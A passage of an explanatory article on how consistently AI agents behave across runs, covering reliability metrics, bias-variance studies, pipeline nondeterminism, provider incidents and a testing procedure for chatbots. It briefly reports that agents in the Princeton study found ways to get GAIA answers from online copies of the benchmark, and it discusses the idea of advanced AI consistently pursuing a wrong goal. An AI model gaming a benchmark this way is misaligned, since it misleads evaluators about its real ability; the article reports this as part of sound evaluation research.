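| Action mix | Whether runs use the same types of action equally often | 0.88 |
| Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same order | 0.82 |
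| Resource consistency | How little cost, time and the number of calls vary | 0.84 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | The same ratio when data formats and field names change | 0.92 |
| Prompt robustness | The same ratio when the task is reworded | 1.00 |
| Calibration | Agreement between confidence and success rate | 0.89 |
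| Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes (0.5 is guessing) | 0.72 |
| Brier | 1 minus the Brier score | 0.84 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.94 |
| Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur | 0.40 |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier measure. It leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

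### How the outcome consistency score works

If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$C = (2\hat p - 1)^2$$

With five runs, there are only three possible scores:

| Successes in five runs | $\hat p$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.04 |

The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. The formula measures only whether the runs agree, so a task scores 1 whether it always succeeds or always fails, and an agent that never solves a task also scores 1 overall.

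An agent whose success on every task was a coin flip would not score 0 in practice. Five flips all agree with probability 1/16, split four to one with probability 5/16, and split three to two with probability 10/16. The average score is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{16}\times 1 + \tfrac{5}{16}\times 0.36 + \tfrac{10}{16}\times 0.04 = 0.2$$

If an agent's true chance of success is $p$ and there are $K$ runs, its expected consistency score is $(2p-1)^2 + 4p(1-p)/K$. Fewer runs therefore make an agent look more consistent. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.33 on average with three runs and 0.04 with 25.

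The preprint used a different formula, which gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. Four readers independently reported the mistake, according to the project's public results page, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Early accounts of the study give an outcome consistency range of 30% to 75%, which comes from the old formula and is out of date.

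The number of tasks also limits what the corrected score can show. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scores 0.829, while the older GPT-5.2 scores 0.795 according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Both scores are possible with three runs of each of the 26 tasks, but not with five. Assuming three runs, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks and GPT-5.2 on six, so the improvement in consistency comes from a single task.

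### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. According to Princeton's *Agent*, GPT-5.5 has a combined consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA. GAIA's open-ended web searches leave an agent more ways to proceed than τ-bench's booking system, which has a fixed set of tools.

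Agents chose similar types of action in each run but took them in different orders. Order matters to an auditor who must confirm, for example, that an agent always checks a customer's identity before changing a booking. The cost of a task also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA.

Rewording a task affected some models much more than others, and it had a larger effect on GAIA than on τ-bench. An agent that misreads a request on τ-bench has few wrong actions available, while on GAIA it may run an entirely different search. Newer models were better calibrated, especially the Claude models, but on GAIA newer models were no better than older ones at recognising which tasks they would fail, and some of the newest were worse.

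Nearly all the agents coped well with tool failures, but this test was mild. The researchers' software made 20% of calls fail and then usually retried them itself, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70% on the three attempts, so only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent. *Claw-Eval* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which up to 60% of calls failed or were delayed. The agents still solved nearly as many tasks at least once in three attempts, but the share they solved all three times fell sharply, a drop that an average over runs can hide.

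### Limitations, criticism and replies

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. It used a language model to judge safety, and those judgements may themselves be unreliable. While preparing the final version, Rabanser and colleagues found and blocked several ways for agents to get the answers to GAIA questions, including from online copies of the benchmark.

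Temperature settings also complicate comparisons over time. The older models ran at temperature zero, but the reasoning models, including several of the newest, do not offer the setting and ran with their providers' defaults. Some newer models may therefore look less consistent because sampling was on. The results reflect what customers get, but they are weak evidence of how capability affects consistency.

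A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of research papers, objects to the preprint's equal weighting of the scores. A bank, for example, would care far more about harmful mistakes than about variable costs. The reviewer also says that the overall score may count the same strength twice if consistent models tend to be well calibrated, and that a model's stated confidence is a poor measure of uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can choose their own weights, and that asking the model for its confidence is the only method available to most users of commercial models.

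They also answer the objection that a sufficiently accurate agent needs no separate measure of reliability. This is true at 100% accuracy, but current agents are far from that, and two equally accurate agents can still differ in whether each fails on the same tasks from run to run. In *New Paper*, an article about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unsupervised high-stakes work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They concede that a straight-line projection of their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

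Consistency is not always desirable either. A brainstorming assistant that suggests the same ideas every time is not much use, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want to leave out some of the scores.

### Are more capable models more consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. The scoring formula may also contribute, because a weak model that reliably fails gets a high consistency score. The Princeton tracker shows the pattern clearly, though in late November 2026 it still listed no model released after May. Both columns of figures are averages over the two benchmarks.

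| Accuracy | Number of agents | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 28% | 2 | 0.69–0.70 |
| 44–53% | 5 | 0.55–0.73 |
| 62–71% | 3 | 0.69–0.71 |
| 75–80% | 4 | 0.81–0.87 |

The least accurate agent is more consistent than every agent with an accuracy between 28% and 71%, but the four most accurate agents are the most consistent. Among agents that solve most of their tasks, greater accuracy goes with greater consistency. This is partly a result of the formula, because an agent with 95% accuracy has too few failures to have mixed results on many tasks.

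*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) proposes that, in general, results vary most on tasks at the edge of what an agent can do, because every run succeeds on much easier tasks and fails on much harder ones. The paper also predicts that variation will not disappear as models improve, because people will give them harder tasks. On this view, a new model should be more consistent on last year's tasks, but not necessarily on the work its users give it.

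A test of a newer model fits the first half of this prediction. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, five times each. It fully completed 40 tasks every time and never fully completed five others. Of the remaining five, it fully completed four tasks on four attempts and one task on a single attempt. If anything less than full completion counts as a failure, the Princeton formula gives an outcome consistency of 0.94. The expected score would be 0.63 if the same number of failures were spread at random across the tasks. The agent's failures are therefore mostly tied to particular tasks, which its operator could list.

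Other recent agents vary more. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of 50 tasks. The share of tasks whose score changed ranged from 18% for an OpenAI model called Sol to 46% for Anthropic's Sonnet. Some scores rose and others fell, so each model's average moved by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a larger set of 87 tasks, differences between runs accounted for nearly a quarter of the variation in Sonnet's scores.

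Averages were similarly stable in *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs. Repeating the whole benchmark changed an agent's average score by 0.6 to 3.9 points, while its score on a single task typically changed by 6.9 to 13.2 points. Someone can therefore learn a good deal from one run of a large benchmark about which agent is better on average, but not about how well an agent will speed up one particular program.

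How much results vary between runs also depends on the kind of work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve machine-learning models for scientific problems. Improvements from routine engineering, such as switching to a stronger underlying model, appeared in every run, while those that depended on a new insight varied more.

### How much of the error is systematic?

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask what share of a model's errors varies between runs, to understand how very capable systems might fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal would make the same kind of error each time, while a "hot mess" would make different errors.

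They divide error into bias, which is the error of the model's average answer, and variance, which is how far individual answers scatter around that average. For a task that a model passes with probability $p$, the failure rate splits as follows:

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

They define "error-incoherence" as the total variance over all tasks divided by the total error. A system that always fails on 30% of tasks and never on the rest has an error-incoherence of 0%. A system with a 30% chance of failing on each task has the same failure rate but an error-incoherence of 70%.

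Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, generally with at least 30 runs per question. The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every case, error-incoherence was higher on questions that led the models to reason for longer or take more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, but difficulty does not fully explain the result, because long runs were also much more incoherent than short runs on the same question, with similar accuracy.

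Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all questions, but the share of their errors that varied between runs depended on difficulty. On easy questions, this share fell as models got larger. On the hardest, it stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced their consistent errors (bias) faster than their inconsistent ones (variance), as if they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

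On the science and general-knowledge questions, Hägele and colleagues gave each run a different random set of worked examples, so some of this variance may reflect sensitivity to the prompt rather than inconsistent answers to the same request. Their main conclusion, that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently, goes well beyond the evidence. The tasks had clear correct answers, and the researchers believe the training goals for these tasks were not seriously wrong. They say that with a badly specified goal, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve.

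### Why the two measures can disagree

The Princeton study and *The Hot Mess of AI* both find that larger models are not always more consistent, but their measures answer different questions. Outcome consistency falls as more tasks have mixed results. Error-incoherence depends on how much of the remaining error is random, so it can rise even when there are fewer mixed results. On a single pass-or-fail task, it is equal to the success rate, because $p(1-p)/(1-p) = p$. A model that improves from 10% to 90% on such a task also goes from 10% to 90% error-incoherence. (With multiple-choice questions, variation among the wrong answers counts too, so the relation is less simple.)

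Applying both measures to the τ-bench results for two OpenAI models shows the difference:

| Model | Failure rate | Tasks with mixed results | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 6 of 26 | 0.79 | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 5 of 26 | 0.83 | 21% |

GPT-5.5 is slightly more consistent than GPT-5.2 by the first measure but noticeably less coherent by the second. It failed about half as often, mainly because there were fewer tasks it failed on every run. The number of tasks it passed on some runs and failed on others hardly changed, so these tasks make up a larger share of its failures. With only 26 tasks, these figures illustrate how the measures work but are not good evidence of a trend.

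After an operator switches to a better model, there will probably be fewer failures, but if a larger share of them are random, a list of tasks to avoid will prevent a smaller share. Combining several attempts then becomes more useful. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions over groups of runs, the variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias stayed the same. But an agent often cannot undo an action, such as refunding the wrong customer or deleting a file, and try again.

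## How can a pipeline be nondeterministic when its parts are not?

The batch size on a server is one example of a general problem. A pipeline is all the components that together produce an output. Suppose one of them calculates $g(x, c)$, where $x$ is the recorded request and $c$ is some other condition, such as the date or the contents of a database. If $c$ can change between runs and the user neither records nor controls it, then $c$ belongs to $z$, and the same request can get different answers even if $g$ is fixed. A pipeline of deterministic components that draws no random numbers can therefore be nondeterministic for its user.

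Ordinary software has the same problem. Haldar's *But LLMs are not deterministic!* lists caches, libraries that update unexpectedly, and threads that run in a varying order, and argues that engineers already build dependable systems from such parts. A pipeline with a language model is harder to manage because a trivial change in the model's input may lead it to a different decision.

### One question, seven steps

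Suppose the insurer's customer asks on Monday, and again on Tuesday in the same words, whether her policy covers a flooded basement. The insurer has turned sampling off and uses a batch-invariant server. Each step that handles her question follows a fixed rule.

| Step | Fixed rule | What might be different on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Use the small model unless its queue is full | The queue is full, so a larger model answers |
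| Memory | Add notes from the customer's earlier conversations | The notes now include Monday's conversation |
| Retrieval | Fetch the five passages closest to the question | A new leaflet pushes the flood clause into sixth place |
| Model | Always pick the highest-scoring token | The provider has replaced the model but kept its name |
| Tool calls | Look up the policy and past claims at the same time, and add each result as it arrives | The claims arrive first |
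| Filter | Send a stock reply if a safety check takes more than two seconds | The check is slow |
| Retry | Try a failed lookup three times, then answer without it | The database is down for a minute |

Some of these differences matter only because the model is erratic. The order in which two lookups arrive has no bearing on the customer's cover. If the model's answer changes with the order, the customer sees an inconsistent service. Testing the model with different wordings may not reveal this weakness. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that coped well with rewording were often brittle when the tools or data around them changed.

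Other differences should change the answer. If the customer's policy expired at midnight, "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday are both correct, and an agent that ignored the date would be more consistent but wrong. The insurer must therefore decide which conditions should affect the answer before it can say which variation is a fault.

### How much does retrieval vary?

A typical retrieval system uses an embedding model to turn each document and the question into lists of numbers, then fetches the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. Comparing the question with every document is slow, so large systems often use approximate search, which examines only the most promising parts of the collection. Some approximate methods make random choices when they build their index.

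Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, found that approximate search can be deterministic. They built each type of index five times with the same random seed, and the same queries returned the same documents in the same order every time. This was also true when they spread the collection over four machines. However, an operator who rebuilds an index with a new seed may get different results.

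Adding documents had a larger effect. Wang and Tallent added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920 and repeated 100 queries. On average, about 80% of the original top 50 documents stayed in the top 50, in the same relative order. Even a perfect search would probably have produced a similar change, because the new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection and would take about a fifth of the places if they resembled the old ones. But an agent that reads only a few passages may no longer see the one it needs to answer the question.

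Changing the embedding model altered the retrieved documents most. Wang and Tallent tested three embedding models, and for the same query, any two shared on average only 43% to 54% of their top 50 documents. Upgrading the embedding model could therefore replace about half of the evidence the language model receives.

Results can be stable if nobody changes the collection or the embedding model. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs, at temperature zero, of a system that stores and retrieves facts from long conversations. The number of correct answers varied by only 13 out of 1,540, though more than 13 individual answers may have changed between runs.

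### How differences compound

Suppose each step in a pipeline, given the same input, repeats its result with probability $r$, independently of the other steps. If no later step can undo a difference, two runs of $n$ steps produce the same final result with probability $r^n$. With $r = 95\%$, two runs agree 81% of the time for a four-step pipeline and 36% of the time for a twenty-step one. For two runs of twenty steps to agree 90% of the time, each step would have to repeat its result 99.5% of the time.

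This estimate is too pessimistic if later steps can correct earlier ones. Two searches may return different passages that state the same rule, for example, so the model reaches the same conclusion from either. Suppose that after two runs diverge, each further step has a probability $m$ of bringing them back together. If $a_k$ is the probability that the runs agree after step $k$, then

$$a_{k+1} = r\,a_k + m\,(1-a_k)$$

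With $r = 95\%$ and $m = 20\%$, agreement settles at 80% however long the pipeline is.

Feedback can make the estimate too optimistic. An agent's actions change the files and records that it reads later, and its growing history may make later decisions harder to repeat. The last row of the table assumes that $r$ falls by one percentage point per step, from 95% at the first step to 76% at the twentieth.

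| Assumption | Agreement after 4 steps | Agreement after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step repeats 95% of the time | 81% | 36% |
| The same, with a 20% chance of recovery at each step | 86% | 80% |
| Repeatability falls by one point per step, with no recovery | 76% | 4% |

Failures that share a cause are also not independent. Suppose a database lookup fails 5% of the time. If failures are independent, three attempts will all fail for one request in 8,000. If every failure comes from an outage that lasts several minutes, three quick attempts will all fail nearly 5% of the time, which is nearly 400 times as often.

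A step's average repeat rate can be a poor guide to a long chain when the rate varies from day to day. Suppose each step in a twenty-step chain repeats its result 99% of the time on nine days out of ten, but only 59% of the time on the tenth, when the servers are overloaded. Each step's average is still 95%. All twenty steps repeat their results 82% of the time on a normal day and almost never on a bad one, which averages to about 74%. Calculating from the 95% average instead gives 36% (0.95^20), which is too low for the period as a whole and far too high for the bad day.

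### Recovery and cascades in real agents

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 agent runs on two invented financial tasks. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 handled each of 50 data problems three times. It reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the problems but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. Many differences in tool use therefore did not affect the decision, but they could still matter. When a trade had a negative price, for example, all three runs quarantined the record but only one called the tool that alerts a person.

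The 84% may also be too high. When Khatchadourian's program could not find a decision in an agent's reply, it recorded "quarantine" by default, and the logs do not show how often this happened.

Other agents recover less well. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another. Variation was greatest on tasks that involve several applications, and the paper suggests that more decisions give early differences more chances to grow. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury warn in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) that the effects of one flawed early step may not show until the end of a run, which can take more than 40 steps.

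A few tasks may cause most of the variation. *ContractBench* (2026) ran its agents at temperature zero with a simulated clock and fixed random seeds, so the test environment behaved the same way each time. Eight of the 33 tasks accounted for most of the remaining variation. In one of them, which required agents to exchange a series of access codes, a single mistake partway through disrupted every later step.

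Consistency also depends on the model. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran a team of data-processing agents three times on the same tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93% of tasks either passed every time or failed every time, compared with 78% to 79% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 runs on a standard set of programming tasks and found that an agent's overall score can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run a tester picks.

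In a system with several agents, variation caused by one agent can be wrongly blamed on another. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system in which one agent ranks possible diagnoses of rare diseases and others then check and explain the ranking. The researchers removed the later agents one at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. The ranking's accuracy changed by up to 2.4 points, even though the later agents cannot affect it. It changed because the diagnosing agent used sampling and ran again each time. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the explaining agent was making the diagnoses worse.

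Variation can also come from the software and hardware around the agents. *ARIA* (2026) had an agent test a car's infotainment system, repeating six scenarios five times each. Runs of the same scenario that reached a verdict always agreed, and most of the variation came from runs that hit a limit on retries or steps. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, changing only the computing resources available to the agents moved scores on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark by 6 points. The marking can vary too. When *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a language model mark the same recorded runs three times, the success rates differed by up to 1.9 points.

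### Faults that affected only some requests

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why Claude gave some users worse answers in August and September 2025. Starting on August 5, the first fault misrouted about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a forthcoming feature that allowed prompts of up to a million tokens. A routine load balancing change on August 29 sent more requests to these servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

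The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. If each message had an independent 16% chance of going to a wrong server, only 17% of ten-message conversations would have avoided the wrong servers entirely. With perfectly sticky routing, 84% would have avoided them, and the other 16% would have used them for every message. This helps explain why some users reported serious problems while others noticed nothing.

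The second fault made some servers assign high probabilities to tokens that did not fit, so a reply in English might contain Thai characters. The third came from a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. The bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

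Anthropic's tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. This recovery stops small differences from compounding but makes their cause harder to detect.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained again, though this time the models had not changed. *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* (The Decoder) reports that the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of a second problem, which affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. The agent therefore lost more of its earlier reasoning when a user returned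 from a long break than when a user had kept working.

The third change, on April 16, was an instruction for the model to write less, which made its code worse. Anthropic says the changes together "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation" because they affected different users at different times. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company's staff missed the problems partly because they and the customers were using different versions of the software.

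### Model changes that nobody announces

Anthropic published its mistakes, but users often cannot tell when a model has changed. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for such changes by sending the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. (An endpoint is one provider's service for one model.) They recorded the probabilities of the first token in each reply. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they looked for large shifts in the average from one 24-hour period to the next.

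They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved models with published weights, which users might reasonably expect to stay the same. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. None of the four providers the researchers contacted confirmed a change, although one, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

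A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), uses near-ties to detect changes to a model. The researchers searched for prompts that produced different first words when repeated at temperature zero. The leading tokens for such a prompt are almost tied, so even a small change to the model is likely to make one of them appear every time. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one, which matched the provider's public changelog, Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters.

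An unexpected difference does not prove that a provider is cheating. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints gave an unexpected distribution of answers. But *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also choose their own temperature settings, hidden instructions and server software, usually without documenting them. *AgentProv* found that hidden instructions can cause text-based audits to flag honest providers as having replaced the model.

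Dishonest replacement can also be hard to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) considers services that use a cheaper model for a fraction of requests. If a service does this for 5% of requests, a customer who checks twenty requests has a 36% chance of seeing only the right model.

### Retraining changes decisions about individuals

The model itself comes from a training pipeline with hidden conditions. Training usually starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, and some hardware operations add numbers in a varying order. Two training runs with the same recipe and data can therefore produce models that are equally accurate but make different decisions about individuals. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

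Suppose a lender trains two models to approve or reject loans, and each is wrong about 100 of the same 1,000 applicants. The models agree about everyone if they are wrong about the same 100 people, but disagree about 200 if their errors do not overlap. Accuracy alone does not show how often they disagree. In the experiments by Qian and colleagues described earlier, retraining also changed measures of fairness between groups.

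Repeated tests of one finished model will not reveal this problem. If the lender retrains every month, an applicant could be refused in March and accepted in April with the same finances. The lender can look for such cases by training several models and comparing their decisions. Fixing the random seed and the order of addition would make the training repeatable, but the decisions on some applications would still depend on which seed was chosen.

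### What engineers can control

The simplest response is version pinning, in which the operator requests a specific version of a model instead of whichever one the provider currently recommends. This moves the version from $z$ to $s$, provided the name always refers to the same model. Together AI's redirection shows that even a name with a version number can end up referring to a different one. Even with the model pinned, the rest of the pipeline can change, as the Claude Code problems showed. An operator can also pin its own prompts, tools and document index, but pinned live data goes out of date, so an agent using last week's policy records may give the same wrong answer every time.

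Full logging can show where two runs diverged, though it does not prevent variation. Khatchadourian recommends recording each tool call with its inputs and results, every error and retry, and the settings that the software actually sent. In his own data, the logs gave a temperature of zero for the Claude runs, although the requests had not set a temperature. In cases where the decision changed between runs, the software had replaced the tools' results with empty lists, removing evidence that could have helped explain the change.

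With record and replay, engineers save the results of a run and feed them back later. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system in which developers mark each point where an agent calls a model, uses a tool or chooses a route. The software saves the input and output at each point. In a full replay, every marked point returns its saved result, so the run repeats without calling the model. Developers can also replay some points and run others live with new code.

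One of Chawla and Koul's examples is an agent that misread an order for about $1,000 of shares as an order for 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer adds a limit to the trading tool, then replays the model's mistaken order and runs the new tool live to see whether it blocks the trade. In all six of their incidents, the faulty code failed tests of this kind and the repaired code passed. Replaying the tool's saved result as well would not have tested the repair, because the new code would never have run.

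These incidents used a simulated model, and the method has gaps. A saved result hides any later change in the clock or database that the tool reads. If the developer forgets to mark a call, it runs live and can still vary. The system does not capture tool calls that run in parallel. A recording contains only one run, so it can show that the new code handles an old mistake but not which mistake the model will make next. For this reason, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures how often the model repeats its recorded action instead of assuming that it will.

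Another response is to let the intermediate steps vary and check their results. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) suggests deciding in advance which properties of a result $y$ later steps will use, written $\pi(y)$. Two results are equivalent for the process if $\pi(y) = \pi(y')$, and a fixed check lets a result through only if $\pi(y)$ meets conditions set beforehand. For a coding agent, the conditions might be that the program passes its tests and that the agent has edited only permitted files, so the code itself can differ from run to run.

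The stage at which an agent's work is checked seems to affect repeatability. Mandl and colleagues cite experiments by Dhage in which restricting an agent's choice of tools and validating its final output had mixed effects on repeatability. Adding a check on the format of the agent's plan before it used any tools removed the remaining variation in most configurations.

A check can still let different results through. If the only condition is that a refund must not exceed $200, refunds of $180 and $200 both pass. The check also has to run before any action the operator cannot reverse. The insurer can discard a draft reply that fails a check, but may be unable to recover a payment the agent has already sent.

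## How can a tester find out which of the three problems a system has?

Suppose three insurance chatbots each answer the question about the flooded basement correctly 70% of the time. Chatbot A answers the same seven of ten phrasings correctly on every run and always gets the other three wrong. Chatbot B answers any phrasing correctly on about seven runs out of ten. Chatbot C is also right on about seven live runs out of ten, but it is right every time when a tester supplies the saved documents and tool results from a successful run.

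A is deterministic but erratic. B and C are both inconsistent, B because its model picks words at random and C because other parts of its pipeline change. A tester can't see these differences in the pass rate, so they have to change one thing at a time and hold the rest fixed.

### The procedure

The tester begins by recording every input they can see, because they can repeat only what they have written down. The record should include the full text that reached the model (with anything a template added, such as the date), the model version, the settings the software actually sent, the retrieved documents, every tool call with its result, and the time. Five tests follow, in this order:

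| Test | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the identical request | Answers differ | The system is nondeterministic, and wording cannot be the whole cause |
| | Answers agree | Frequent variation is unlikely, but rare variation and sensitivity to wording are still possible |
| Repeat it with the pipeline's intermediate results frozen | Answers still differ | The model or its server varies |
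| | Answers now agree | The variation came from something frozen |
| Unfreeze one component at a time | Variation returns | That component is enough to cause it |
| | Variation does not return | The cause is another component, a combination, or a condition that did not change during the test |
| Reword the request, keeping its meaning | Some wordings pass much more often | The system is erratic |
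| | All wordings pass about equally often | These wordings do not explain the failures |
| Try to predict the failures | A simple predictor beats guessing | The failures have a pattern that the operator can use |
| | It does no better than guessing | The failures are random, or the predictor is too weak |

The tester should spread the identical requests over several days, start a new session for each one and clear any notes the chatbot has kept. Twenty requests sent within a minute will probably run against the same document index and software version, so C could give the same answer to all of them.

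To freeze the pipeline, the tester replays the saved results of every component except the model, which runs live. Ideally, the tester does this with recordings of both a successful run and a failed one. C should always succeed with the documents and results from the successful run and always fail with those from the failed run. If it succeeds with both, the recording of the failed run does not include whatever caused the failure, such as an update to the model.

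If the answers still vary when everything else is held fixed, the tester can turn off sampling, where the provider allows it. Any remaining variation comes from the server, for example from rounding or from routing some requests to a different version of the model.

Unfreezing one component at a time can miss a cause that involves two of them. A slow database, for example, may change the answer only if a filter also has a time limit. The tester can also work in reverse, freezing one component while the others run live, to see whether the variation stops. To explain a single failed run, it is quicker to swap in data from a successful one. The tester replays the failed run with the documents retrieved in the successful run, and if the answer is now right, the documents were the cause. If the model varies, each swap needs several runs.

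Rewording is a fair test only if the meaning stays the same. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on automated marking, Kishore (2026) recommends that two experts confirm in advance that different versions of the marking instructions mean the same thing. The same check suits ordinary requests. Each wording also needs several runs. Romanou and colleagues, who ran each wording only once, describe their estimate of the variance due to wording as an upper bound. The tester should also alternate between wordings. If one wording is run ten times on Monday and another ten times on Tuesday, the effect of a pipeline change between the two days could be mistaken for an effect of wording.

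A simple predictor might use the length of a request, its topic or the phrases in it. The tester should evaluate it on runs it was not trained on. For A, a predictor that has learned which phrasings fail would be right every time on those ten. For B, no information about the request helps. For C, a predictor given only the request would do no better than chance, but one also given the retrieved documents might forecast nearly every failure. Such an improvement is further evidence that the cause lies in the pipeline.

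### One hundred runs of each chatbot

Suppose the tester runs each of the ten phrasings ten times, live, and counts the correct answers:

| Chatbot | Correct answers out of ten, for each phrasing | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 70 |
| B | 7, 8, 6, 7, 9, 5, 7, 8, 6, 7 | 70 |
| C | 8, 7, 7, 6, 7, 9, 6, 7, 5, 8 | 70 |

If $p_w$ is the share of correct answers for phrasing $w$, $W$ is the number of phrasings and $\bar p$ is the overall share, the formula that earlier split the variance between and within inputs does the same for phrasings:

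$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{W}\sum_w (p_w-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between phrasings}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{W}\sum_w p_w(1-p_w)}_{\text{within phrasings}}$$

The total variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ for every chatbot. For A, the variance between phrasings is $(7 \times 0.3^2 + 3 \times 0.7^2)/10 = 0.21$, which is 100% of the total. For B, the variance is 0.012 between phrasings and 0.198 within them, or 6% and 94% of the total. Even the 6% is probably due to chance, because if B's true success rate were 70% for every phrasing, ten runs of each would still produce a share of about 9% between phrasings on average.

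With only one run per phrasing, every $p_w$ would be 0 or 1, so the part within phrasings would always be zero and B would look exactly like A.

C's live results look like B's. To tell them apart, the tester records ten live runs and replays each recording ten times with only the model live. For C, seven of the recordings always lead to a correct answer and three never do, so all the variance is between recordings. For B, every recording leads to a correct answer about seven times in ten, so nearly all the variance is between replays of the same recording.

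Each chatbot needs a different remedy. Chatbot A's operator could rewrite incoming questions into a phrasing that works, or ask each question in three different phrasings and take the majority answer. With three phrasings picked at random from these ten, the majority answer would be right 82% of the time.

Asking B the same question several times and taking the majority answer improves its accuracy. If the runs are independent and the answer is yes or no, the majority is right 78% of the time with three runs and 92% with eleven. Voting does little for C if the runs are close together, because they will probably all use the same faulty documents. C's operator has to repair the component that changes, for example by pinning the document index or making the chatbot wait for a slow lookup.

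Lowering B's temperature may only turn it into a system like A, which repeats one answer to each phrasing whether or not it is right. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found a shift of this kind when comparing models on CRUXEval, a benchmark about the behaviour of short programs. The total uncertainty was similar at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but at 0.8 most of it came from variation between repeated answers to the same question, while at 0.2 most came from differences between questions.

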